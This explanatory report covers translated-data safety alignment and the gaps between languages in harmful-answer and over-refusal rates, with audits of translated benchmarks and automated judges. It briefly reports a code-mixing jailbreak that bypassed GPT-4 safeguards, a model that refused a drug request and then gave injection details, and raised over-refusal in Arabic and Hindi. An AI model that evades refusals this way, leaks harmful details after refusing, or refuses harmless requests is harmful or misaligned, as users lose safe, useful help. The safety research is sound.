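# Aligning language models across languages with translated data, and why gaps between languages persist

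## How translated data is used to align a model in many languages

After a large language model has learned to write, its developers train it further to follow instructions, answer in ways people prefer and refuse harmful requests. Most examples for this later training are in English, so developers who want the same behaviour in Bengali or Latvian often machine-translate the examples and train on the translations. Some also use the pairing of a text with its translation as a training signal.

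Researchers in this area use the word "alignment" for two things. Preference alignment means training a model to favour responses that people prefer or that written rules call for, which includes refusing harmful requests. Representation alignment is how closely a model's internal activations for a text match those for its translation, where activations are the numbers the model computes while processing the text. Representation alignment does not by definition include safe answers, so researchers have to measure whether it leads to them in practice.

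### Training on uneven amounts of text

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. Apertus, an open family of models from Swiss universities, is a useful example because its developers published the full training process. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, report pretraining on 15 trillion tokens from 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the data in languages other than English. Near the end of pretraining, they added parallel data (texts paired with their translations) from the European Parliament and other sources. They then fine-tuned the model on roughly four million prompts with good answers, in 149 languages. Preference alignment came last, using responses scored by a reward model, a separate model trained to score responses by how much people would prefer them.

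A 40% share for other languages is unusual. Few developers disclose the mix of languages in their training data, so *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) estimated it by having each model write 100,000 passages without a prompt and counting the languages. This method assumes that a model's unprompted writing resembles its training text. For Llama 2, whose developers did publish the figures, the estimated ranking of languages agreed fairly well with the published one (rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80). The estimated share of English was 92.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1, 74.9% for Google's Gemma 3, and 73.4% for Alibaba's Qwen 3, where Chinese made up most of the rest. In a sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, English made up 43.0%. Russian made up almost a tenth of that sample, but 0.4% of the estimate for Llama 3.1.

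A high-resource language has much text available for training, and a low-resource language has little. The corpus in *MrBERT* (2026), which describes a family of multilingual text encoders, held 4.12 trillion tokens of English, 10.4 billion of Slovenian and 5.0 billion of Latvian, or about 830 English tokens for every Latvian one. No agreed threshold separates the two classes. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) classifies Polish as low-resource, though the MrBERT corpus had 44 billion tokens of it. *MPO* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) classifies Bengali and Swahili as low-resource but Korean and Arabic as medium-resource. Results for "low-resource languages" in two papers may therefore concern quite different languages.

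Data quality is also uneven across languages. The Apertus developers filtered web text for quality only in the 20 languages with the most data, because the amount available fell sharply beyond those.

A model's dominant language is the one in which it is strongest, usually English. A target language is one to which developers want to extend a behaviour. Cross-lingual transfer occurs when training in one language improves behaviour in another. If transfer were perfect, developers would not need to translate English preference data.

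### Why developers translate

Safety data is even more dominated by English than web text is. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, published up to December 2024. English was the only language in 113 of them (78.5%). Ten were only in Chinese, and Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French had one dataset each. The remaining 16 combined English with other languages. One of these covered 106 languages through automatic translation from English, while the other 143 datasets together covered 31. Most of the datasets are for testing, and the reviewers counted only six that contain good example conversations made specifically for training.

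Research papers are also skewed toward English. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from the main computational linguistics venues and found about ten times as much safety work on English as on Chinese, the second most studied language. They also looked at 24 top-ranked models whose developers had published a report. Twenty of the models offered broad multilingual support, but only five reports described multilingual safety training and adversarial testing.

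Writing new preference data in every language takes native speakers, time and money. A translation system can turn an English dataset into a Swahili one in an afternoon. The two datasets are parallel, so a developer can compare the model's behaviour on the same request in both languages.

### One preference pair through the pipeline

A preference pair is a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response. For example, an English prompt might ask how to pick the lock on a neighbour's door. The preferred response opens with "I can't help you get into someone else's home" and recommends a locksmith for anyone locked out of their own. The rejected response explains how to pick the lock.

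The developer first translates all three texts. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) sampled 3,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, an English preference dataset, and used the model gpt-5-chat to translate them into Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Bengali. Zhao and colleagues translated 100 English safety pairs into six languages with Google Translate.

Translation can introduce errors into the training pairs. If "pick the lock" is translated as "choose the lock", the prompt becomes a harmless shopping question and the pair teaches the model to refuse it. If "can't" loses its negation, the preferred response becomes an offer to help with a break-in. Probably more often, the translation keeps the meaning but uses stiff wording that no native speaker would use. Zhao and colleagues warn that translations into low-resource languages are often noisy, with odd phrasing and inaccurate content.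 *CAPO* (2025) uses the raw machine translation as the rejected response and a human-corrected version as the preferred one, whereas the basic pipeline uses raw machine translations as preferred responses.

Translated data omits harms that the original English dataset doesn't cover, such as some regional insults. Yong and colleagues give the example of "banana", which in South-East Asia can be an insult for people of Asian descent who have supposedly taken on Western values.

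The next step is filtering. Krasnodębska and colleagues built RefusEU, a set of refusal pairs in 12 European languages. They translated the instructions for writing the data and then generated prompts and answers directly in each language, but their filter would work equally well on translated pairs. A language identifier removed text in the wrong language. The filter kept a pair only if two guard models (classifiers that label text as safe or harmful) both labeled the prompt harmful and the refusal safe, and at least one labeled the rejected response harmful. A filter like this would probably remove the question about choosing a lock. It does not check whether the wording is natural, and its accuracy is limited by how well the guard models work in each language.

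The developer then trains the model on the remaining data. The standard method in *Language Chain in Alignment* is supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimization, with English and target-language pairs in the same batch.

The last step is to test the model in the target language, usually with harmful prompts that are themselves translations and have errors of their own. English test items can also leak into the training data in translation, where a search for exact copies misses them. The Apertus developers found hundreds of translated test problems in the datasets they had gathered for fine-tuning.

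The basic pipeline can make a model safer in some languages with very little data. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 700 pairs, made up of the 100 English pairs and their translations, and measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. On MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful prompts, the ASR fell from 52% to 16% in Korean and from 50% to 23% in Bengali, but barely changed in Swahili, from 37.8% to 37.1%. On AdvBench-X, another translated test, the Swahili ASR fell from 49% to 18%, which suggests that the training did have some effect in Swahili.

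### The loss that the training minimises

Earlier methods trained a reward model first and then used reinforcement learning to move the language model towards responses with high scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the assumption that every response has a hidden reward and that the probability of people preferring one response to another is σ(difference in reward), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. For a model that earns as much reward as possible while staying close to a reference model, the reward of a response can be written in terms of the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so that term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.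 The loss for one pair is then

$$
\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(d_w - d_l)\big), \qquad d_w = \log\frac{p(y_w)}{q(y_w)}, \qquad d_l = \log\frac{p(y_l)}{q(y_l)}
$$

and training minimises its average over all pairs. Here y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. p is the probability that the model in training gives to a response when it has read the prompt, and q is the probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy from just before preference training. The log-ratios d_w and d_l therefore measure how far training has raised or lowered the probability of each response. The constant β controls how closely the model stays to the reference; a larger value allows less drift.

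With β = 0.1, the two models are identical at the start, both log-ratios are zero, and the loss is −log σ(0) = −log 0.5 = 0.693 in every language. If training brings the log-ratio of the preferred response to 4 and that of the rejected response to −6, the difference is 10 and the loss falls to −log σ(1) = 0.313. Log-ratios of −5 and −15 would give the same loss, even though both responses would have become less probable. Hernández-Cano and colleagues list this as a known weakness of such methods, which can shift probability away from both responses towards text unlike anything in the training data.

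If the preferred response is a stiff translation, training raises the probability of the stiff wording along with that of the refusal, because the loss has no term for fluency. If the rejected response also reads more naturally, the model can lower its loss by favouring awkward text over natural text, without learning anything about burglary. This problem matters more if DPO depends heavily on the preferred response, and Pan and colleagues (2025), whose result *CroCo* (2026) draws on, found that the quality of that response is the main factor in DPO's performance.

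A translation that swaps the meanings of the two responses does more damage. If it turns the refusal into an offer of help and the harmful answer into a warning, a model that has already learned to refuse, with a margin of 10 in favour of the safe text, has a difference of −10 on this pair and a loss of −log σ(−1) = 1.313. DPO also weights each pair by how wrongly the model currently orders it. The swapped pair gets a weight of σ(1) = 0.731, which is 2.7 times the σ(−1) = 0.269 given to a sound pair with the same margin. If five pairs in a hundred are swapped and the model has reached that margin on all of them, the five account for an eighth of the total weight. Rafailov and colleagues needed this weighting because their models could degenerate without it, but it also gives a mistranslated pair more weight the better the model has learned the right behaviour. Sensitivity to this kind of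 noise led Zhao and colleagues to train towards the model's English reward gap instead, which measures how much more probable the model finds the safe response than the unsafe one, per token.

### Measuring the result

ASR is the usual measure of safety, and lower is better, but a model can score zero by refusing every request. Measuring over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests such as the question about choosing a lock, reveals this problem. A third measure, language consistency, is the share of responses written in the language of the prompt. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and found an ASR of no more than 2% in any of their 12 languages. However, the model almost always refused with the same English sentence, which is safe but of little use to someone who reads only Latvian.

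Even ASR varies with how researchers score the answers. Krasnodębska and colleagues use two guard models to judge whether a response is harmful and a third to settle disagreements, so a garbled reply may well pass as harmless. Zhao and colleagues count an attack as failed only if the model gives a meaningful refusal. If a model writes a language badly, the two rules could produce quite different rates from the same answers.

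Average scores across languages don't show how poorly a model does in its worst language. Yong and colleagues took published harmlessness scores (higher is better) for several older chatbots and added each model's score in its worst language. Vicuna averaged 69.3 and scored 94.0 in English, but only 18.4 in Bengali. ChatGPT had a higher average than Google's PaLM-2 (85.6 against 82.2) but a lower worst score (62.6 against 70.1).

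Comparing languages by the absolute gap (one rate minus the other) can also give the opposite result from comparing them by the ratio (one rate divided by the other). The ASR figures below are from Krasnodębska and colleagues and cover two versions of Llama 3.1 70B. The first is Meta's instruction-tuned model. The second is a version from which other people had removed the refusals, and which the researchers then retrained with DPO in all 12 languages.

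| Version | High-resource | Low-resource | Absolute gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's instruction-tuned model | 1.61% | 4.42% | 2.81 points | 2.7 |
| Retrained in 12 languages | 0.17% | 0.77% | 0.60 points | 4.5 |

After retraining, the rates of harmful answers in different languages are closer in absolute terms but further apart as a ratio. The absolute gap matters more to a speaker of Slovenian, because the chance of a harmful answer has fallen by more than three percentage points on average across the low-resource group. The ratio also depends on very few cases. With 1,400 test prompts per language, 0.17% across six languages is about 14 harmful answers, so a few more or fewer would change the ratio noticeably.

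## Tests of finished models: how large the gaps are

The simplest way to look for a gap is to give a finished model the same questions in several languages and compare the answers. Developers do this before a release and publish some of the results in a system card, a document that describes a model's tests and known risks.

### Harmful requests in seven languages

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, covers harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. When Anthropic sent the requests directly to the model without a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message), the ASR was 5.33%. On claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, the ASR was 0.47%. Over-refusal was 0% without the system prompt and 0.34% on claude.ai. Neither test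 included the monitoring that Anthropic adds in production.

Without a system prompt, the model did worse than its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, mostly on requests about illegal drugs. It tended to refuse the explicit request and then give practical details. In one case it declined to name a dose for injection but described how to inject more safely. Anthropic deliberately grades strictly, so it flagged many such answers even when they discouraged drug use. A grader that checked only for a refusal would have passed them. A fair comparison between languages therefore needs a grader that detects such details as reliably in Hindi as in English.

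These rates are totals for all seven languages, so there could still be a gap between languages. In February 2026, Anthropic published separate rates for each language in the card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, alongside results for older models. The table shows results for three of these models, with Anthropic's harmless-response rates converted to ASR.

| Language | ASR: Sonnet 4.5 | ASR: Opus 4.6 | ASR: Sonnet 4.6 | Over-refusal: Sonnet 4.5 | Over-refusal: Opus 4.6 | Over-refusal: Sonnet 4.6 |
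|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.42% | 0.90% | 0.61% | 0.04% | 0.35% | 0.21% |
| Arabic | 1.87% | 0.13% | 0.50% | 0.06% | 1.08% | 0.45% |
| Chinese | 2.73% | 0.37% | 0.71% | 0.13% | 0.52% | 0.34% |
| French | 1.59% | 0.29% | 0.72% | 0.09% | 0.51% | 0.24% |
| Korean | 2.98% | 0.29% | 0.69% | 0.07% | 0.80% | 0.43% |
| Russian | 2.02% | 0.40% | 0.90% | 0.05% | 0.33% | 0.25% |
| Hindi | 2.13% | 0.23% | 0.20% | 0.13% | 1.03% | 0.94% |

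Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the three models, was safest in English, and its attack success rate (ASR) was about twice as high in Korean. Opus 4.6 was least safe in English, where its ASR was about seven times its rate in Arabic. For Sonnet 4.6, English ranked in the middle. Across these seven languages, the newer models show no general disadvantage for languages other than English.

Some of the differences are too small to mean much. Anthropic gives a margin of error of 0.06 percentage points for Sonnet 4.6's overall rate, but none for single languages. If each language had the same number of prompts, the margin for one language would be about √7 times as wide, or 0.16 points, and the margin for a difference between two languages would be about 0.22 points. The 0.70-point difference between Russian and Hindi is well outside that margin, but the 0.10-point difference between English and Chinese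 is within it.

Arabic and Hindi had the lowest ASR and the highest over-refusal in both of the newer models. The same was true of Claude Opus 4.5, although French tied with them on ASR. This suggests that these models are more cautious overall in Arabic and Hindi, rather than better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Sonnet 4.6 is less likely to give a harmful answer in Hindi than in English, but more than four times as likely to refuse a harmless question.

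The requests in this test were also so easy that scores had little room left to improve, so Anthropic wrote harder versions. It disguised the intent of the harmful requests and gave the harmless ones elaborate justifications. Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.04% of the standard harmless requests in English but 8.50% of the harder ones. Anthropic ran the harder versions only in English, so a gap between languages could still appear on them.

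### Languages with less text

Anthropic's seven languages do not include Bengali, Swahili or Yoruba. Evidence on languages like these comes mostly from academic work, much of it on older models. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a 2026 review by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, selected 50 studies from about 1,500 search results. The earliest evidence it describes is from 2023, when researchers found that GPT-4's refusals were weaker in low-resource languages.

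Later studies found gaps in the same direction. In 2024, Deng and colleagues found that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. Krasnodębska and colleagues found a similar ratio of 2.7 for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, although their low-resource languages are all European. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) tested 12 languages of India and found that safety was steadily lower in languages with fewer resources. They also found that requiring the model to answer in a fixed data format led to more refusals without stopping the attacks, so counting refusals alone would have made the models look safer than they were.

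Most tests use one language per prompt, but many people mix languages in conversation. Song and colleagues (2025) mixed languages within harmful prompts and got past the safeguards of GPT-3.5 in 67% of cases and those of GPT-4 in 40%. Both models are old, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems. Lemofouet and colleagues point out that people across much of Africa routinely mix languages with no intention of attacking a model.

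A model with a low ASR can still cause harm that ASR doesn't measure. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b rarely gave harmful answers in Krasnodębska and colleagues' tests, but Inuwa-Dutse (2025) collected examples in Hausa, a major language of West Africa, in which it recommended toxic local products as safe for people. Asking whether a product is safe isn't a harmful request, and a refusal would not help much. The model needs accurate information about the product to give the right answer, which is a matter of ability as much as of preference alignment. Inuwa-Dutse's examples show that the failure occurs, but they don't provide a rate to compare with the ASR figures.

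Weak command of a language can also make a model look safer, because a garbled answer may be judged harmless. Shen and colleagues (2024) found that models gave more unsafe answers and followed instructions less reliably in low-resource languages. As a model's command of a language improves, its harmful answers could become more usable unless it also gets better at refusing harmful requests.

Several newer benchmarks cover more languages, and they differ in where their prompts come from:

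| Benchmark | Languages | Source of the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| XSafety (2024) | 10 | 28,000 items covering 14 kinds of safety problem |
| PolygloToxicityPrompts (2024) | 17 | 425,000 prompts taken from naturally occurring text |
| LinguaSafe (2025) | 12 | A mix of translated, adapted and natively written prompts |
| ML-Bench (2026) | 14 | Prompts based on regional regulations |

African languages have fewer safety benchmarks than other multilingual regions, according to Lemofouet and colleagues.

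Deployed chatbots often rely on a guard model as well as the main model's own refusals, and guard models also have gaps between languages. Shan and colleagues (2025) trained a guard model, SEALGuard, on 266,000 local and translated prompts in nine languages, with a focus on South-East Asia. It improved the rate of successful defence by 48% over LlamaGuard, a widely used guard model built mainly around English. Part of that lead may come from training SEALGuard on the same kind of prompts that were used in the test.

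### Why so few languages have good safety data

The survey by Yong and colleagues helps explain why there is so little evidence. Of the nearly 300 publications they collected, a little over 200 concerned safety. English-only papers outnumbered all the others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024, although work on other languages also grew. The difference was largest in preference alignment and in jailbreaking, the study of prompts that get around a model's refusals.

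When researchers do study another language, they usually study it alongside many others. Afrikaans appears in only one of the papers, which covers about 30 languages. A paper that broad can report a score for Afrikaans but has little room to examine whether the prompts make sense to Afrikaans speakers or which harms the prompts leave out.

Yong and colleagues found that 50.6% of English-only papers never named the language they studied, while every paper on another language did. A reader could easily mistake a result about refusals in English for one about refusals in general.

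Developers' choice of test languages may also make models look better than they are. According to Yong and colleagues, multilingual adversarial testing mostly covers the languages that developers used in fine-tuning, so languages without safety training mostly go without safety tests too. People can still use the model in some of these languages, because it has picked them up from stray text in its pretraining data.

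### Why the gap in ability depends on the task

The best models now score highly on multiple-choice tests of knowledge across many languages. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% on GMMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, averaged 89.0%. Fable 5.1 averaged 93.0% on MILU, a test of culturally specific knowledge in English and ten languages of India.

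The model's overall MILU average of 93.0% means that the average gap between English and the ten Indian languages is at most 7.7 points, and probably much less. The gap would be that large only if the model had answered every English question correctly, in which case the ten Indian languages would average 92.3%.

The GMMLU average is less informative about any one language, because it covers 42 of them. If the model scored 96% in 39 languages and 68% in the other three, the average would still be 94.0%. Anthropic does not give scores for individual languages, though it notes that the quality of Claude's output varies by language. The Sonnet 4.6 card in February was the first in which Anthropic measured the gap in accuracy between English and several low-resource languages.

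Higher scores don't always narrow the gap with English. In 2024, OpenAI published results for models tested on about 500 questions each in English and five African languages. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 80.3% in English, 62.1% in Swahili and 6.1% in Amharic. GPT-4o mini, a newer model, scored 93.9% in English and 42.7% in Amharic, so the gap between those two languages fell from 74.2 points to 51.2. In Northern Sotho, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 26.9% and GPT-4o mini scored 37.4%. That was a smaller improvement than in English, so the gap grew from 53.4 points to 56.5.

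Multiple-choice tests also leave out much of what people use chatbots for. *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Raji and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) compares them with tests in which the model has to write an answer that a program can check. The paper calls the multiple-choice tests static, because their questions are a fixed list, and the written-answer tests functional.

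Their functional mathematics test, CL-GSMSym, starts from 100 templates. In one, a person buys apples of two colours, and the model must work out the total. A program fills in the name, colours and two numbers. Only the numbers affect the answer, so the program can compute it for every version. The researchers generated 50 versions of each template in each language and tested the models on a random 500 of them.

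Their instruction-following test, CL-IFEval, has 371 prompts with conditions that a program can verify, such as how a response should begin or end. The researchers translated both tests from English into French, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic and Yoruba with Google Translate, and at least two native speakers of each language checked the translations. They also dropped prompts about capital letters, because Arabic and Hindi have none.

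The study covered six open models, including Aya Expanse 32B, which its developer Cohere markets for its multilingual ability. The gap for each model is the difference between its scores in its best and worst languages. Among English, French and Spanish, Aya Expanse had an average gap of 5.89 points on the static tests but 25.88 points on CL-IFEval. With 371 prompts per language, chance could account for a difference of about seven points between two scores, far less than the gap on CL-IFEval.

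The results for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on the same three languages show how much the task matters:

| Test | What the model has to do | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Belebele | Choose an answer about a short passage | 3.00 points |
| M-MMLU | Choose an answer to a knowledge question | 4.78 points |
| CL-GSMSym | Solve a maths problem generated from a template | 8.6 points |
| M-GSM | Solve a maths problem from a fixed list | 14.4 points |
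| CL-IFEval | Write a response that meets stated conditions | 31 points |

To answer a Belebele question, a model must understand a passage well enough to recognise the right option. CL-IFEval requires it to write in the target language while following given conditions. A model could read Spanish about as well as English and still be much worse at controlling what it writes in Spanish.

The scoring can widen the gap further. One score that Ojewale and colleagues compute counts a prompt as correct only if the response meets all its conditions. Suppose a model meets each condition 90% of the time in English and 80% in Spanish, and its failures are independent. It would then succeed on 73% of three-condition prompts in English and 51% in Spanish, so a gap of 10 points per condition becomes 22 points per prompt.

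Functional tests don't always show a larger gap than static ones. In mathematics, Qwen3-8B's gap was 8.6 points on the functional test and 14.4 on the static one, M-GSM. M-GSM has only 250 questions per language, so chance could explain the difference.

Including Yoruba changes the comparison again. On Belebele, the models scored between 79% and 93% in English but below 32% in Yoruba, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. On CL-IFEval, they scored between 56% and 88% in English and between 12% and 23% in Yoruba. Ojewale and colleagues found that the gap tends to be smaller on CL-IFEval than on Belebele when low-resource languages are included. Yoruba scores are very low on both tests, and the lower English scores on CL-IFEval leave less room for a gap, so the smaller gap does not mean that the models are more capable in Yoruba when they follow instructions. The researchers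 broke down the results by type of instruction for three models, and all three failed every Yoruba prompt about how to begin or end a response.

The ranking of models can depend on the test. Aya 23 35B, an older Cohere model, beat Aya Expanse and Qwen3-8B in Yoruba on Belebele, a reading comprehension test, but not on CL-IFEval. A developer who looked only at reading comprehension could pick the wrong model for Yoruba speakers. All six models are small by 2026 standards, so the sizes of these gaps may not carry over to a system like Fable 5.1. But a gap can be a few points on one test and 30 on another, which is a good reason not to judge such a system by its GMMLU score alone.

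### Why a gap does not reveal its cause

The usual explanation for these gaps is a shortage of text. In the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026), the economist Daniel Gerszon Mahler plots the number of speakers of each language against the number of web addresses with pages in it. English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, while some languages with hundreds of millions of speakers have a small share. Mahler plausibly argues that AI models are therefore less accurate in such languages, but he does not measure their accuracy.

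Qwen3-8B's gap among English, French and Spanish was 3 points on one test and 31 on another, even though its training text was the same for both. The amount of text in each language can't fully explain that difference unless writing to instructions takes much more training text than reading does. The model's developers may have fine-tuned it on instructions mostly in English. Errors in the translated prompts or the checking program could also lower the scores. For example, if a prompt requires a certain word, a program that searches for its exact form would reject a correct Spanish sentence that uses the plural.

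Testing finished models can show that a gap exists and how large it is on a given test, but a single score combines the effects of pretraining, fine-tuning, preference alignment, translation and grading. Comparing models doesn't separate these effects either. English was the safest language for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the least safe for Opus 4.6, but Anthropic doesn't publish the mix of languages at each stage of training, so outsiders can't tell which difference between the two models caused the reversal.

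## Audits of the tests: how much of a gap is measurement error

Researchers build most multilingual tests by translating English ones. If a translator changes the meaning of a question, or a grading program marks a correct answer wrong, the model can lose a point in that language that it keeps in English. The final score doesn't distinguish these errors from weak ability. To tell them apart, someone has to read the questions the model got wrong.

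### Correcting a mathematics test

*Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) audits MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems professionally translated into ten languages. Ojewale and colleagues call this test M-GSM, and the developers of Gemini, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-V3 all report scores on it.

Peter and colleagues at Google first tested 11 models using a standard prompt and its grading code, both published on Kaggle, a site that hosts benchmarks. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French, a gap of 17.6 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 15.2 points lower in French than in English. Neither model lost more than 5.2 points in Swahili or Telugu, which have far less training text than French, so a shortage of text could not explain the French result.

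Some of the questions were mistranslated. In one English problem, a glass costs $5 but every second glass costs 60% of that. In the German version, each additional glass costs 60%. Sixteen glasses therefore cost $64 in English (eight at $5 and eight at $3) but $50 in German (one at $5 and fifteen at $3). A model that follows the German wording will answer 50 and be marked wrong, because the answer key still has 64. A model can only get 64 by misreading the German, guessing what the translator meant, or remembering the English original. Another English question is about the number of girls who are not in the scouts, but its German translation is about the number who are.

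The grading code caused about half of the French gap. It looks for the word "Réponse", deletes commas after it, takes the last number and treats a full stop as a decimal point. If a model writes two thousand as 2.000, a common format in French, the code strips the zeros and records 2. It also turns a price of 12,00 into 1200. In Bengali, models often answered in Bengali digits, which the code does not match to the answer key. Gemma 3 27B scored 45.2% in Bengali with the original code and 86.4% on the same questions with better code.

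The new code takes the last number in the response and ignores separators, which works because every answer is a whole number. Peter and colleagues then repaired the questions, starting with translations that most of the strong models got wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro translated these again, Gemini checked that the facts were unchanged, and the models answered the new version. If they still failed, the researchers repeated the process or reworded the English. They changed 22 of the English questions, including one whose answer did not follow from its text and one that did not specify whether a starfish counts as a fish.

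The table shows how many percentage points three of the models scored below their own English results, before and after both corrections. A negative number means the model did better than in English.

| Language | GPT-5: before | GPT-5: after | gpt-oss-20b: before | gpt-oss-20b: after | Gemma 3 12B: before | Gemma 3 12B: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 17.6 | 1.2 | 13.2 | 2.0 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
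| Spanish | 5.6 | 0.8 | 6.0 | 1.2 | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| German | 4.0 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| Russian | 2.4 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Chinese | 3.6 | −0.4 | 6.4 | 0.4 | 8.8 | 7.6 |
| Japanese | 6.4 | −0.4 | 10.8 | 4.4 | 13.2 | 9.6 |
| Thai | 3.6 | 0.8 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 6.4 | 7.6 |
| Telugu | 5.2 | 0.0 | 9.2 | 1.6 | 11.2 | 6.8 |
| Bengali | 3.2 | 0.4 | 15.2 | 4.8 | 20.4 | 11.6 |
| Swahili | 2.4 | 1.2 | 22.0 | 18.4 | 13.2 | 12.0 |

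GPT-5's largest remaining gap, 1.2 points, is three questions out of 250. The smaller models still have real gaps. In Swahili, gpt-oss-20b misses 46 more questions than in English, and the corrections removed hardly any of Gemma 3 12B's gap. Peter and colleagues suggest that weaker models may reason less well across languages or have seen too little text in them.

The repair method probably inflates the strongest models' scores, because it rewrites the questions they fail and stops when they succeed. This bias can't explain the whole improvement, though, since the new grading code alone raised GPT-5's French score by 10 points. The method also misses errors that don't stop models from answering correctly, such as "Thursday" in place of "Tuesday" in a German problem that most models solved. The strongest models now answer nearly every MGSM question correctly, so the test can't show whether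 they have gaps between languages in harder mathematics.

Ojewale and colleagues found a larger gap for Qwen3-8B on MGSM than on their own mathematics test, whose translations native speakers had checked. The faulty French questions may also explain this difference.

### Errors in machine-translated tests

Professionals translated MGSM, but many larger tests are machine-translated. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) examines EU20, a set of English tests that DeepL translated into 20 European languages. Four language models marked the translation errors in a sample of questions. The study then compared how eight other models did on questions with and without errors, controlling for whether each model had solved the English original.

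Accuracy was 5.6 to 7.5 points lower in cases with a translation error, depending on which model marked the errors. GPT-5.2 found at least one error in 63% of cases, which works out to an average drop of about 4.3 points across the whole sample. In a French ethics question, "wrong" was translated as "faux", which means false, and in a Danish science question, a car's stopping distance became its stopping time.

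The estimate is rough, because GPT-5.2 agreed only moderately with professional translators about where the errors were. Questions that are hard to translate may also be harder for other reasons. Still, a model that scores four points lower in Danish than in English on a test like this may be just as good in Danish. The models' ranking hardly changed when Thellmann and colleagues estimated scores without the errors, so such tests are better for ranking models than for measuring gaps between languages.

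Translation can also make a test easier. Suppose a model must say which object is too big in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". In French, the adjective "grand" is masculine, like the word for trophy, while the word for suitcase is feminine, so the model can choose the right answer by grammar alone. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) documents this problem in translations of Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. It also lists systematic errors in Global-MMLU, the test that Anthropic's system card calls GMMLU.

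Careful work can keep prompts natural. Native or fluent speakers rated the prompts in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness.

### How far automated judges agree

Safety tests have no answer key, so researchers usually have another language model judge the responses. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that use such judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. In many of them, the researchers relied on a single judge and trusted its verdicts too readily.

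The simplest way to check a judge is to count how often it agrees with another judge or with a person. That count is misleading when nearly all responses deserve the same label. Two judges that each call a random 95% of responses safe will agree about 90% of the time without reading any of them. Researchers therefore use measures such as kappa, which subtract the agreement expected by chance:

$$
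\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}
$$

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) gave five models the same correct answers in many languages and asked whether each answer was correct. Agreement between a judge's verdicts in different languages averaged a kappa of about 0.3 and was especially low for low-resource languages. Neither larger judges nor the multilingual model Aya Expanse were reliably more consistent.

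That average exaggerates the problem, because a good judge would accept every answer, and kappa can be low when nearly all verdicts are the same, even if few differ between languages. On a reading test, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers and had a kappa of only 0.14, which corresponds to about 96% raw agreement between languages. The five datasets also included the uncorrected MGSM, so a judge that rightly rejected $64 as the answer to the German glass problem would have been counted as both wrong and inconsistent.

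How reliably language models judge safety depends heavily on what they are judging. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), six models judged the same responses in English and five machine translations. For requests about violence and other obvious harms, agreement on whether a response was safe fell from 0.60 in English to 0.42 in Telugu, on a scale similar to kappa. Agreement on whether the response was a refusal was 0.90 in English and 0.92 in Telugu. For advice in regulated fields such as finance, agreement on safety was close to zero in every language, including English. The sample of obvious harms had only 56 requests, so the drop in Telugu could partly be chance.

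Agreement between models doesn't show that they are right, and comparisons with people are rarer. The largest here is a joint exercise by government bodies including the AI safety institutes of Singapore, Japan and the UK. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report how often a judge's label differed from a human annotator's in ten languages:

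| Language | Labels that differed |
|---|---|
| English, Cantonese, Malay, Swahili | 5% or less each |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

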